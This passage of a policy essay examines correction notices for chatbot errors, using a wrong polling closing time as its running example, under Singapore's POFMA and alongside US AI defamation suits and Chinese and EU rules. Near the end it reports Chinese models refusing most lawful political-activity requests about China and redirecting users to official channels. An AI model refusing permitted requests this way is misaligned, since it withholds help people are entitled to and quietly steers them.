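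A second study, of 1,568 people, used a large "FALSE" stamp and found bigger effects. Participants would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when no headlines were stamped. When some were stamped, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped false headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. The increase for unstamped false headlines disappeared when the researchers also stamped true headlines "TRUE".

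This could matter for a chatbot whose output filter misses some wrong answers, because a voter who has seen the chatbot flag other mistakes might be more likely to trust the wrong answers it doesn't flag. The experiments used headlines, so this may not happen in a chat. Putting the official closing time under every answer about voting hours should avoid the problem, much as the "TRUE" stamps did.

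### Timing and memory

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines, with a "true" or "false" tag before, during or immediately after each one. A week later, participants rated the same headlines without tags. Tags shown after the headline had reduced mistakes by 25.3%, and tags shown alongside it by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand had no consistent effect. People probably remember a correction better when it gives them feedback on a judgement they have just made.

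That is encouraging for notices to voters who have already read the wrong time, but the corrections tested came only seconds after the falsehood. A chatbot company's notice might arrive the next day, when the voter has half forgotten the conversation. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a longer delay might even help, since delayed feedback sometimes improves learning, but they did not test one. No experiment seems to have tested notices sent days later to people who saw a falsehood on a platform, although POFMA can require prescribed companies to send such notices.

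The effects of corrections also fade. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a two-week experiment, found that warnings on fake political news helped briefly before partisan bias returned. This matters less for polling hours, because few voters have a partisan reason to prefer one closing time over another, and they need to remember the right time only until the polls close. A reminder on the morning of the vote would probably do more good than one sent two weeks earlier.

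### Who the correction comes from

Distrust of fact-checkers weakens a correction but doesn't eliminate its effect. Among participants with less trust in fact-checkers, Martel and Rand's labels still reduced belief by 12.9%, a little under half the overall effect, and willingness to share by 16.7%.

Whether a correction explains itself may matter more than who issues it. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated their trust in different fact-checks from 0 to 1. Flags without explanations averaged 0.59 when they came from experts and 0.57 when they came from other users, while user-written notes that gave reasons averaged 0.63. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections work best when they explain in detail why a claim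 is wrong. Even then, they reduce false beliefs without eliminating them.

The main evidence on POFMA notices is a survey. The Singapore institute RSIS analysed 1,004 responses in *How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?* (2024). In each of ten cases, more than 80% of respondents believed the government's clarification over the original post. RSIS took this as a sign that the Act is "fit for purpose".

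An opinion survey is weak evidence that correction notices change beliefs, because it can't show how many people would have doubted the post anyway or noticed the correction while scrolling. There seem to be no experiments on POFMA notices, so nobody knows how much they change beliefs. Many directions have gone to critics of the government, whose regular readers may be the least inclined to trust a minister. If Martel and Rand's results carry over, the notices would still have some effect on those readers, but less than on others.

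More than half of RSIS's respondents thought the Act prevents falsehoods from spreading, but just over a third thought it stops people from creating them. The *MDDI-MinLaw Joint Statement on Print Correction Notices under POFMA* gives some support to those who doubt the second effect. The ministries say The Online Citizen kept publishing falsehoods despite 24 Correction Directions in six years, which is why they ordered a notice in the Straits Times.

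Correction doesn't seem to make people on X post less misleading material either. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note. They found no overall change in misleading posts, and the quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts beforehand later posted 10.2% more in total. The case for correction notices therefore depends on their effect on readers.

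### Warnings and links in chatbots

In May 2025, Google and the Ad Council surveyed 1,503 Americans, and 70% said that generative AI gets things wrong at least sometimes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that the respondents disliked general reminders that AI makes mistakes and preferred advice to double-check.

Knowing about mistakes doesn't necessarily change what people do. In one experiment in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 people received AI-written versions of their political opinions. Those in the warning groups had to acknowledge a pop-up disclaimer twice. Even disclaimers that described a specific distortion, such as making opinions seem more extreme, had no reliable effect on whether people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. This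 result may not apply to election information, since a voter who might miss an election has more reason to check it than someone has to edit a well-written paragraph they like.

Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer, 75% reported checking AI output at least some of the time, but click records suggest that people rarely do so through the links provided. The Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that these users clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when there was none. They clicked the summary's own sources about 1% of the time.

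Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even so, the students mostly ignored the references. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with Pew's.

The survey and the click data can both be right, since people may check by starting a new search, and many questions aren't worth checking. About 11% of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. But a wrong answer, such as a closing time of 6 p.m., can look ordinary and give them no reason to check.

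Users may not notice a bad source even when an answer links to it. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, found no evidence that participants noticed invalid references, although they spent more time on answers that had references. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), once people had checked the citations, they trusted answers with random citations no more than answers without any. A link therefore seems to protect mainly the few people who open it.

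### When the chatbot corrects itself

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) is the closest test of who should deliver a chatbot's correction. In this small experiment, 120 people chatted with "Drew", a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, a third of them received the correction from a web page, a third from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from Drew.

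On a seven-point scale, belief in the claim fell by 2.61 points after the web page, 3.00 after Dr. Kerry and 2.79 after Drew's own correction. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but with at most 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of half a point. Trust in Drew did differ, averaging 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction and about 4.8 in the other two groups.

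The correction method that protects a chatbot's reputation would appeal to the company, but it may not be good for users, who have just learned that the chatbot can be confidently wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded participants 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

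So people can learn to doubt a bad adviser, but only if someone tells them it was wrong. If a notice gives only the right closing time, misinformed voters won't learn from it that the chatbot made a mistake. Including the error would inform them, but it might also make people warier in general. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, based on experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, found that fact-checks and similar measures can make people more suspicious of true information as well as false. With an election days away, giving only the closing time seems better, because the urgent task is to get people to the polls.

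A wrong answer may also weaken the correction notice beside it. *Beyond Detection* (2025) tested an AI system that explains whether claims are true. The system's correct explanations were about as persuasive as those of expert fact-checkers, but its incorrect ones could undermine a correct human fact-check shown alongside them. A chatbot's fluent argument for 6 p.m. could have the same effect on a notice underneath, which is a reason to replace the answer where possible.

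A correction can be short. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied AI conversations about conspiracy theories and found that roughly halving their length made no detectable difference to how much belief fell. Belief fell much less when the AI was told to persuade without evidence. For polling hours, the evidence could be a single line naming the election office as the source.

### A private chat before polling day

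On a social network, other readers can reply to a false post, but nobody else sees a chatbot's answer in a private chat. Losing those replies may not matter much. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, found that brief corrections from other users reduced belief in false claims only slightly, and often not significantly. It matters more that nobody else can report the error or write something like a Community Note. Only the voter who received the answer could object, and they have no reason to.

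The results on reposts apply poorly to chatbots, since most private answers never spread widely. But if a chatbot wrongly tells a voter that polls close at six, the voter might repeat it to the rest of the household, and a correction sent to the voter's account would reach the household only if the voter passed it on.

The voter may also have acted on the mistake before a notice arrives. Someone who left work early and voted at five has lost very little. The people at risk are those who can't get to a polling station before six and have given up. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 misinformed voters are in that position. Suppose also that the company can contact 57% of them, as in the earlier estimate, that half of those contacted see the notice in time, that 90% of those who see it believe it, and that 80% of those who believe it can still go. The correction would then save about 205 votes.

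These percentages are guesses, apart from the 57%, which depends on an invented example. They still show where improvement would matter most. If everyone who saw the notice believed it, the total would rise only to 228. If 90% saw it in time instead of half, the total would rise to 369. Experiments that show everyone the correction can't measure how many people would see it in time, and none of those described here followed people from a chatbot's wrong answer to a polling station.

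Every figure in the calculation depends on the deadline, which here is the close of polls at 8 p.m. A notice at noon on polling day gives voters time to rearrange their evening, while one at 7.45 p.m. helps only people who live near a polling station. A notice after 8 p.m. comes too late for anyone to vote, though it can still explain what went wrong.

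## Who would be liable for the falsehood and for failing to correct it

A company whose chatbot told voters the wrong closing time, 6 p.m., could face three kinds of liability. It could be ordered to correct the answer, punished for ignoring the order, and held liable for the original error. It may have to correct the answer even if it was not at fault, and it may still face a lawsuit after correcting it promptly.

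### Complying with an order and paying for it

A company must comply with a correction order even if it was not at fault. Under the Act's text on Singapore Statutes Online, the order can go to a recipient outside Singapore and can require action abroad, so a company can't avoid the duty by keeping its staff and servers in California.

The recipient of the order also pays the cost of complying. Correcting a false answer about polling hours could cost little, since it might only require adding a sentence to the chatbot's instructions and emailing some users. A newspaper notice would cost more.

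POFMA gives recipients only one way to pass the cost on. A company that had to carry a General Correction Direction can sue the author of the falsehood for its reasonable costs, but only if the author broke section 7, which makes it an offence to knowingly spread a falsehood. If a minister responded to the chatbot's mistake by ordering broadcasters and social networks to announce that polls close at 8 p.m., those companies would probably have to bear the cost themselves, because the chatbot company didn't know about the mistake. It also isn't clear that a chatbot's answer has an "author" they could sue.

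### Penalties for ignoring an order

A company that ignores a Correction Direction or a Stop Communication Direction without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$500,000. For a Targeted Correction, General Correction or Disabling Direction, the maximum is S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. An individual who ignores any of these orders faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both.

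Oddly, a chatbot company that counts as the speaker faces half the maximum fine it would face as an intermediary, although a speaker seems more responsible for a falsehood. Parliament probably expected intermediaries to be large platforms and speakers to be individuals or small publishers, but a chatbot company can be both very large and the speaker.

The daily fines start only after a conviction, so they would put little pressure on a company in the last week of a campaign. Kokila Annamalai's trial for defying a direction, reportedly the first of its kind, came seven years after the Act took effect. Blocking would be more useful to a minister who needs to act quickly. If someone ignores a Correction Direction and is still communicating the falsehood on a website, the minister can have internet providers block that website. But blocking a chatbot because it gives 2% of voters the wrong time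 would also cut off the 98% who would have read the right time.

An intermediary that publishes a hard-to-see notice commits an offence only if it then ignores an order from the minister to improve the notice. The penalties are the same as for ignoring the original direction.

### Why the offences of spreading falsehoods rarely fit

Section 7 forbids doing anything "in order to communicate" a statement in Singapore while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is false and likely to cause one of the listed harms, such as influencing the outcome of an election. The section is about a particular statement, and nobody at the company knew that some answers said polls close at 6 p.m., although every chatbot company knows that its chatbot makes mistakes. The company also runs the chatbot to answer questions, not in order to tell people that polls close at 6 p.m.

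Section 8 covers anyone who makes or alters a bot with the intention of communicating a falsehood through it. This excludes a developer that tries to train an accurate model and partly fails, but clearly includes someone who rewrites a chatbot's instructions so that it tells voters in opposition areas to come before six. A company can be fined up to S$500,000, or S$1 million if the falsehood is likely to cause one of the listed harms. The basic offence requires no harm, so it seems to cover even researchers who build a chatbot to tell volunteers in Singapore something false, as in the experiment with Drew and the spinach.

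Section 9 is more awkward for chatbot companies. It makes it an offence to take payment for a service while knowing that someone is using it, or will use it, to communicate even one false statement of fact in Singapore. Read literally, this could cover any paid chatbot, because its maker knows that some of its answers will be false. A court would very probably read the section more narrowly, as aimed at people who sell their services to disinformation campaigns. But the offence depends on what the company knows, so it couldn't rely on good intentions alone.

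### Five versions of the polling-hours error

The table shows, for each kind of service, who would probably be liable under POFMA if it gave the false closing time. The last column also covers possible civil claims, which depend on other laws.

| Version | Who would have to correct it | Maximum penalty for ignoring the order | Who might be liable for the original falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The developer | S$500,000 | The developer, if it was careless or ignored a warning |
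| A newspaper's chatbot, built on another company's model | The newspaper | S$500,000 | The newspaper; possibly the developer, if the model was defective |
| A bot posting on a social network | The company that operates the bot; the host platform | S$500,000 for the operator; S$1 million plus daily fines for the platform | The operator, if careless; a user who tricked the bot |
| An openly released model on a hobbyist's website | The hobbyist | S$20,000 and 12 months in prison | The hobbyist, if careless; anyone who altered the model to mislead voters |
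| A user's repost of the answer on a social network | The user; the host platform | S$20,000 and 12 months in prison for the user; S$1 million plus daily fines for the platform | The user, if they knew it was false |

The first version is the simplest because the developer is also the deployer and there is no host platform. The voter who asked the question is the person misled and has nothing to correct.

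In the second version, the newspaper offers the chatbot to its readers and can add the official closing time itself. The developer might also be liable, because the Act covers anyone who *causes* a statement to be communicated. But the Act excludes people who merely provide a "computing resource service", which it defines as hardware or software that enhances a computer's processing or storage, with cloud computing as one example. A developer that rents out its model could claim this exclusion, though a model that composes the answer does more than add processing power.

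Holding the newspaper responsible would be consistent with a Canadian ruling against Air Canada, whose chatbot had promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to honour. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) recounts that Air Canada called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The airline lost because a company is as responsible for what its chatbot tells customers as for what its website tells them. The newspaper could try to recover its costs from the developer under their contract, but it would still have to comply with the order.

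When a bot posts the falsehood on a social network, the platform may have to show a notice but is not guilty under section 7, which exempts acts done to provide an intermediary service. The offence best fits a user who tricks the bot into posting "Polls close at 6 p.m." to keep people from voting. The maximum prison sentence rises from five years to ten if that person used the bot to spread the falsehood faster.

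The fourth version is the harshest on individuals. A hobbyist who ignores an order could go to prison, while a company that does the same can only be fined. The developer that published the model might have helped cause the answer, but it could fairly argue that compliance is technically impossible because it can't add a notice to the hobbyist's website. If the hobbyist lives abroad, blocking the site may be the only practical sanction.

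A user who reposts the answer in good faith can still receive a Correction Direction. Adding "the chatbot says" probably wouldn't help, since The Online Citizen lost its case even though it had attributed the allegations to someone else. A user who posts the screenshot to point out the mistake is in a different position, because in context that post doesn't claim that polls close at six. The chatbot company remains responsible for the original answer, but a notice in one private chat wouldn't reach the people who saw the screenshot.

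None of these orders compensates a voter who stayed at home because of a wrong poll closing time. In its May 2026 reply on AI errors, Singapore's government mentioned contract and tort law, but a lost vote has no market price and the error doesn't damage anyone's reputation. People who have lost business or had their reputation damaged have a clearer claim, and they have brought the main American lawsuits over chatbot errors.

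### The American damages cases

By October 2025, no American court had awarded damages in a defamation case about a chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. None of the three cases below has reached a judgment on whether Google is liable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted nine American suits over AI libel by June 2026.

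The most closely watched case is Starbuck v. Google. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained on X in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she told him that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. Starbuck wrote to the company again on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters.

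The lawsuit is about 22 later statements, from 14 August to 17 October 2025. They include invented accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record and a claim that Starbuck took part in the Capitol riot of January 2021. Google doesn't argue that any of them are true. It asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not properly alleged that other people received the statements, that Google was at fault, or that he had suffered harm.

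On 24 July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true at this stage and ask only whether he could possibly succeed, which is a low standard even by American rules. Google had assumed for its request that an AI's output can be defamatory, so the judge didn't decide that question. Starbuck can now seek evidence from Google, but he still has to prove his case. He had brought a similar case against Meta and later dropped it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

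Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a better chance. It says Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it, and cited sources that contained no such claim. According to the complaint, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 because of what Google showed. The company first put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

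The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes this case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River seems not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. The only significant ruling so far is procedural. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota state courts because Google had moved it to federal court too late. No court appears to have ruled since on whether Google is liable.

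In a third case, James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, alleging that the false statements had continued until late September. Google had argued that its disclaimers stop users from taking the overviews as fact, but the judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

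### Fault when nobody wrote the words

Nobody at a chatbot company reads an answer before the user sees it, whereas a reporter and an editor usually read a newspaper's sentences before the public does. A court deciding whether the chatbot company was at fault for a false answer therefore has to look at what its staff did before the answer, such as how they tested the system, or after it, such as how they handled complaints.

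Starbuck, like Walters, is a public figure and must prove actual malice, which depends on what the company knew or suspected, not on the model's internal state. Adams says the knowledge must be "brought home" to the people in the company who were responsible for the publication. Google objected that Starbuck had written to its legal department and not to the engineers in charge of its AI. Adams would not reject the claim for that reason, partly because managing an AI tool is a team effort. If a court accepted Google's argument, a company could protect itself by never passing complaints on to its engineers.

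Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately designed its AI to defame him, and that the AI gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. His evidence for both allegations is the AI's own answers to him. Adams allowed both because they were possible, but said that evidence gathered later could change the outcome. The AI's answers are very weak evidence, because a model that generates false accusations can also generate a false confession, and a chatbot normally has no access to records of what it told other users.

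A private person or company in the United States usually has to prove only negligence, which means a lack of reasonable care. One well-known test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who suggested in 1947 that failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose adding the official closing time to the chatbot's instructions would cut the wrong answers from 4,000 to 200, and a quarter of the voters given a wrong answer would miss the election. Adding it would take a few minutes and save 950 votes, so leaving it out would be negligent even if a vote were worth only a few dollars. If retraining the model to prevent the last 200 errors then cost S$10 million, the company would be paying S$200,000 for each of the 50 votes saved, which a court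 would be unlikely to require.

The test is harder to apply before anyone knows which facts a chatbot gets wrong. A company can't add a verified sentence for every fact, but it can reasonably be expected to add one for election dates and hours, because they matter a lot and officials publish them in advance.

### What changes once someone reports the error

Suppose an election official emails the chatbot company at noon on the day before the vote and includes a screenshot of the chatbot giving the wrong time. From then on, the company can't say it had no way of knowing. If it does nothing, identifiable people at the company have decided to leave the chatbot as it is.

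This is why the American plaintiffs stress their complaints. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) suggests that if Google's executives and lawyers knew about the false statements about Starbuck and the company kept publishing them, that might be enough to show actual malice. In Walters, by contrast, nobody had warned OpenAI before ChatGPT produced the false summary. Keene says that he complained to Google three times in 2025, and that the company apologised privately and called the statements an unknown error by its AI.

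A report would also strengthen a prosecution under section 7 of POFMA, because the company would have reason to believe that some answers were false. The prosecutor would still have to show that the company kept the chatbot running "in order to" communicate the false time. The company could reply that it was trying to give the correct time. That defence would be more convincing if it had spent the afternoon working on a fix.

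A company that knows about one falsehood doesn't necessarily know about the next. Starbuck's complaint in 2023 was about the white supremacist, while most of the statements in the lawsuit are about sexual misconduct and other crimes. Adams had not seen the 2025 letters and didn't know which statements they listed. In Keene's case, an overview in June 2026 allegedly repeated the claim about a life sentence that he had complained about a year earlier, but another in September called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Google's failure to stop the first claim would be much harder to excuse than the appearance of the second, though repeated complaints show that a system is unreliable about a particular person. The polling-hours example avoids most of this difficulty because every wrong answer makes much the same mistake.

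### Strict liability, negligence or a duty that begins with notice

Under strict liability, a company would be liable for the harm a wrong answer caused, however careful the company had been. Schneier and Sanders come close to this view. They argue that a company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their inaccuracies, and that a company shouldn't escape liability by using AI instead. They accept that some uses of AI would then stop being profitable.

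Their comparison supports negligence better than strict liability, at least for defamation in the United States, where a newspaper is generally liable for a reporter's false sentence only if someone was at fault. Strict liability would spare victims from having to find out what went wrong inside the company. But some errors will remain whatever the company does, so the surest way to avoid paying damages is to stop answering. Schneier and Sanders themselves estimate that Google's AI summaries contain errors 16,000 times a second, most of them harmless. If each misinformed voter could claim S$1,000, the 4,000 wrong answers would cost S$4 million, and the company might well refuse to discuss elections, depriving the other 196,000 voters of a correct answer.

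This objection is much weaker against a strict duty to *correct*, because a notice costs far less than damages.

Under a negligence rule, a careful company wouldn't pay for errors it couldn't reasonably prevent. Loh Yu Tong, in a LawTech.Asia essay on offensive speech by chatbots, prefers an offence based on negligence to one based on intent. Developers, deployers and outsiders who maliciously interfere with a chatbot would owe a duty of care. Such an offence would cover careless companies, which mostly escape sections 7 and 8. The main problem is proof, because the company holds the test results and logs, and a claimant may need an expert to explain what a more careful company would have done. Walters offered no such evidence, which was one reason he lost. A voter with no financial loss would have little reason to hire an expert.

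A duty that begins with notice avoids much of that difficulty, since a dated email is easy to prove. It also resembles the notice rule for search engines that Google relied on in Germany (UTS, 2026). But the duty might not begin before the polls close. Someone harmed by a public web page can usually find it and complain, whereas the 4,000 voters have no reason to complain about an answer they believe, and an official may need to ask 149 questions to have a good chance of seeing the error.

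A rule based only on notice could also discourage testing, because a company's own tests might give it the knowledge that makes it liable. A negligence standard works better here because a company that never checks what its chatbot tells voters about polling hours is careless even if nobody has complained.

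## How a correction power for chatbots could be designed

A legislature that wanted companies to correct their chatbots' errors could borrow from two existing systems. China has regulated generated text since 2023, and the EU has begun to apply its rules for very large online services to ChatGPT. Neither has an equivalent to a Correction Direction for chatbot answers. China's rules focus on stopping bad output and repairing the model, while the EU's rules deal with how a company manages risks across a whole service.

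### China's rules on generated text

Article 14 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers that discover illegal content to act against it promptly, for example by stopping its generation or removing it. They must also correct the problem through measures such as training the model further, and report to the authorities. Article 4 prohibits "fake and harmful information", which could well include a wrong closing time for the polls.

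Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of online content, so a company can't easily argue that it is only an intermediary. Providers include companies that offer a model through a programming interface, so both the developer of a model and a company that deploys it seem to qualify. But Article 14 does not require anyone to tell users that an earlier answer was wrong. In the polling-hours example, the provider would have to stop the chatbot from repeating the error but could leave the 4,000 misinformed voters believing it. A Correction Direction, by contrast, requires a notice telling readers that a statement is false but generally lets the statement stay up.

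Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or give it a deadline to fix the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, adds numerical targets. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank that must grow or change every month, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks, including subversion, discrimination and false and harmful information. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.

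This is probably the closest existing model for an error-rate test, but it would do little to prevent wrong answers about polling hours. A 2% error rate is well within the limit. Even a chatbot that always gave the wrong closing time could pass, because few of the 1,000 questions would be about closing times. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the English translation, also thinks it is unclear how far the stricter requirements can be enforced.

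Regulators enforce the 2023 measures. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) describes a case in Chongqing, where an operator's chat function had produced banned material. The regulator set a deadline for fixing the problem and formally warned the staff responsible. TechNode (2026) reports that in April 2026 the national regulator cited the measures against three apps, including the video editor CapCut, for failing to label AI-generated content.

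A national campaign that began the same month dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in its first phase, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Regulators in Zhejiang province had companies improve how well their systems judge meaning and run frequent regression tests, which repeat old test questions after a change. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September the companies behind Doubao, Qwen and other chatbots had tightened their review of training data and output. The published cases involve banned material, impersonation and missing labels, and none seems to concern an ordinary factual mistake by a chatbot.

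### What EU law requires

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet extra duties, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to elections.

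Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties come with independent audits and that approved researchers can request data. Those data might include voters' real questions, which outside testers otherwise lack. But the Commission based the designation on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and hasn't settled whether the duties extend to answers ChatGPT gives without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway. If it doesn't count as one, the duties might cover the 1,500 wrong answers that came from web pages but not the 2,500 that came from training.

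The DSA doesn't require a company to make sure any particular answer is true or to tell users about a mistake. After an election, the Commission could investigate whether OpenAI had taken the risk of wrong voting information seriously and eventually fine the company, but that kind of supervision takes months.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 doesn't impose a general duty of accuracy either. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content. "High-risk" systems must be accurate, and these include systems intended to influence how people vote, but a general chatbot isn't intended for that, even if it answers questions about polling hours. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but don't have to correct individual answers. Someone in the EU who wants a specific answer corrected must rely mainly on national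 courts, or on the GDPR if the error is about them.

### Five designs compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the polling-hours example, in which the fact is simple and the deadline is short.

| Design | Speed | Coverage | Can outsiders check that it worked? | Cost | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POFMA directions, unchanged | Hours to days after someone finds the error | Uncertain, because the company's role is disputed | Hardly | Low, apart from legal disputes | High for claims about the government |
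| POFMA directions, amended to name generated answers and deployers | The same, with fewer disputes | Wide, including future answers | Hardly, unless the law adds a test | Low to moderate | Highest |
| Court injunctions only | Usually weeks | Only errors that someone takes to court | Partly, when the applicant sees the error again | High for each case | Lowest |
| Duty to correct on notice, with a maximum error rate | Hours after a report | Any reported error on a listed subject | Yes, if an auditor can see the tests | Moderate | Low if the list is short |
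| System-wide testing, reporting and public logs | Possibly before anyone complains | Whatever the tests include | Yes for tested facts | High and continuous | Moderate, because someone chooses the tests |

An amendment to POFMA could be short. It would expand the definition of "material" to include text that software generates for a single user, make the deployer the usual recipient of correction orders, and let a minister identify a falsehood by its meaning rather than its exact wording. It could also require a notice on every answer about a subject, including correct ones.

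But the amendment would expand the power as well as clarify it, because ministers would gain lasting influence over future answers on any subject the Act covers. There would still be no test of whether the correction had worked.

Leaving the decision to courts avoids most of that danger. But even the quick injunction from Aachen took almost four weeks from the first complaint, and a misinformed voter has no reason to sue before the election. An election office could instead apply to a judge on call, though only about errors it had already found.

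Under a duty to correct on notice, the legislature sets the obligation in advance, so nobody has to issue an order for each error. A valid notice would contain the wrong answer, the correct fact and a link to an official source. The source is needed because anyone could send a notice, including someone trying to mislead voters about when polls close. If the company disputed the notice, an independent reviewer would decide within hours.

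The company would then have to show that its chatbot's error rate was below a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5% and the company tests the chatbot on 3,000 questions sampled from those that voters actually asked. The company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit only if the chatbot makes at most eight errors. A company that had cut the rate to 0.1% would expect three errors and would pass more than 99% of the time. A company that had left the rate at 2% would expect 60 errors and would almost never pass.

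A company could avoid this duty by not looking for errors, but system-wide duties would require it to look. Before an election, the company would load the official voting facts, test the chatbot on each one daily in every language it supports, and publish a log of corrections. Each entry would give the false claim, the correct fact and its source, when the company learned of the error, and the test results after the fix. Every important fact would need its own error limit, because a chatbot could meet a single overall pass mark like China's while always getting one fact wrong.

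Daily testing costs money even when there are no errors, and a newspaper with a small chatbot might stop it from answering questions about elections. Lawmakers could reserve the heaviest duties for very large services, as the DSA does, but small chatbots can mislead voters too.

There is also a case for having no correction power. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that few researchers have questioned the assumption that unregulated chatbot output would cause severe harm. Voters given a wrong closing time may also see news reports, posters and the election office's website, so some of the 4,000 would learn the right time anyway. But people seldom check an answer that looks ordinary, and those who miss the vote can't vote later. Zhang's objection therefore seems a better reason to keep the power narrow than to have none.

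For wrong chatbot answers about polling hours, the duty to correct on notice and the system-wide duties look strongest. They don't require a minister's decision, and compliance depends on whether the chatbot now gives voters the right answer.

### The objection about hidden control

A power that is fairly mild when it applies to posts may become much stronger when it applies to a chatbot. The argument has four premises:

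1. An order about a post leaves the post visible beside the notice, so readers can compare the two.
2. A company that receives an order about a chatbot's answers will often comply by changing the system that writes them.
3. The change can affect every later answer on the subject, including accurate answers that nobody disputed.
4. Users see neither the earlier answers nor the change.

If these are all true, a government could use the same legal power to control more speech, with less chance that anyone would notice.

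Posts usually stay visible under POFMA, although East Asia Forum's article disappeared after its first direction. Singapore's Court of Appeal relied on this visibility in finding that a Correction Direction does not restrict free speech. That reasoning wouldn't easily apply to an order that led a company to replace an answer for everyone.

POFMA's correction powers require only a notice, so the premise about how companies comply is a prediction about companies, not a description of the law. It is plausible because adding a sentence to a chatbot's hidden instructions costs less than building a notice and is less embarrassing. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that companies can change these instructions instantly and with little expertise. They give the example of Grok, whose tone changed soon after Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with. No government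 ordered that change, but a company could obey an order in the same way. China's Article 14 goes further, because providers are expected to change the model.

### Evidence from Chinese models

Chinese models offer the best evidence of how far restrictions can spread and how hard they are to see. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, varying only the city names and the word for the government in each request. Four leading Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about an invented place. Kimi, for instance, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined when the cities were Chinese and pointed the user to official channels.

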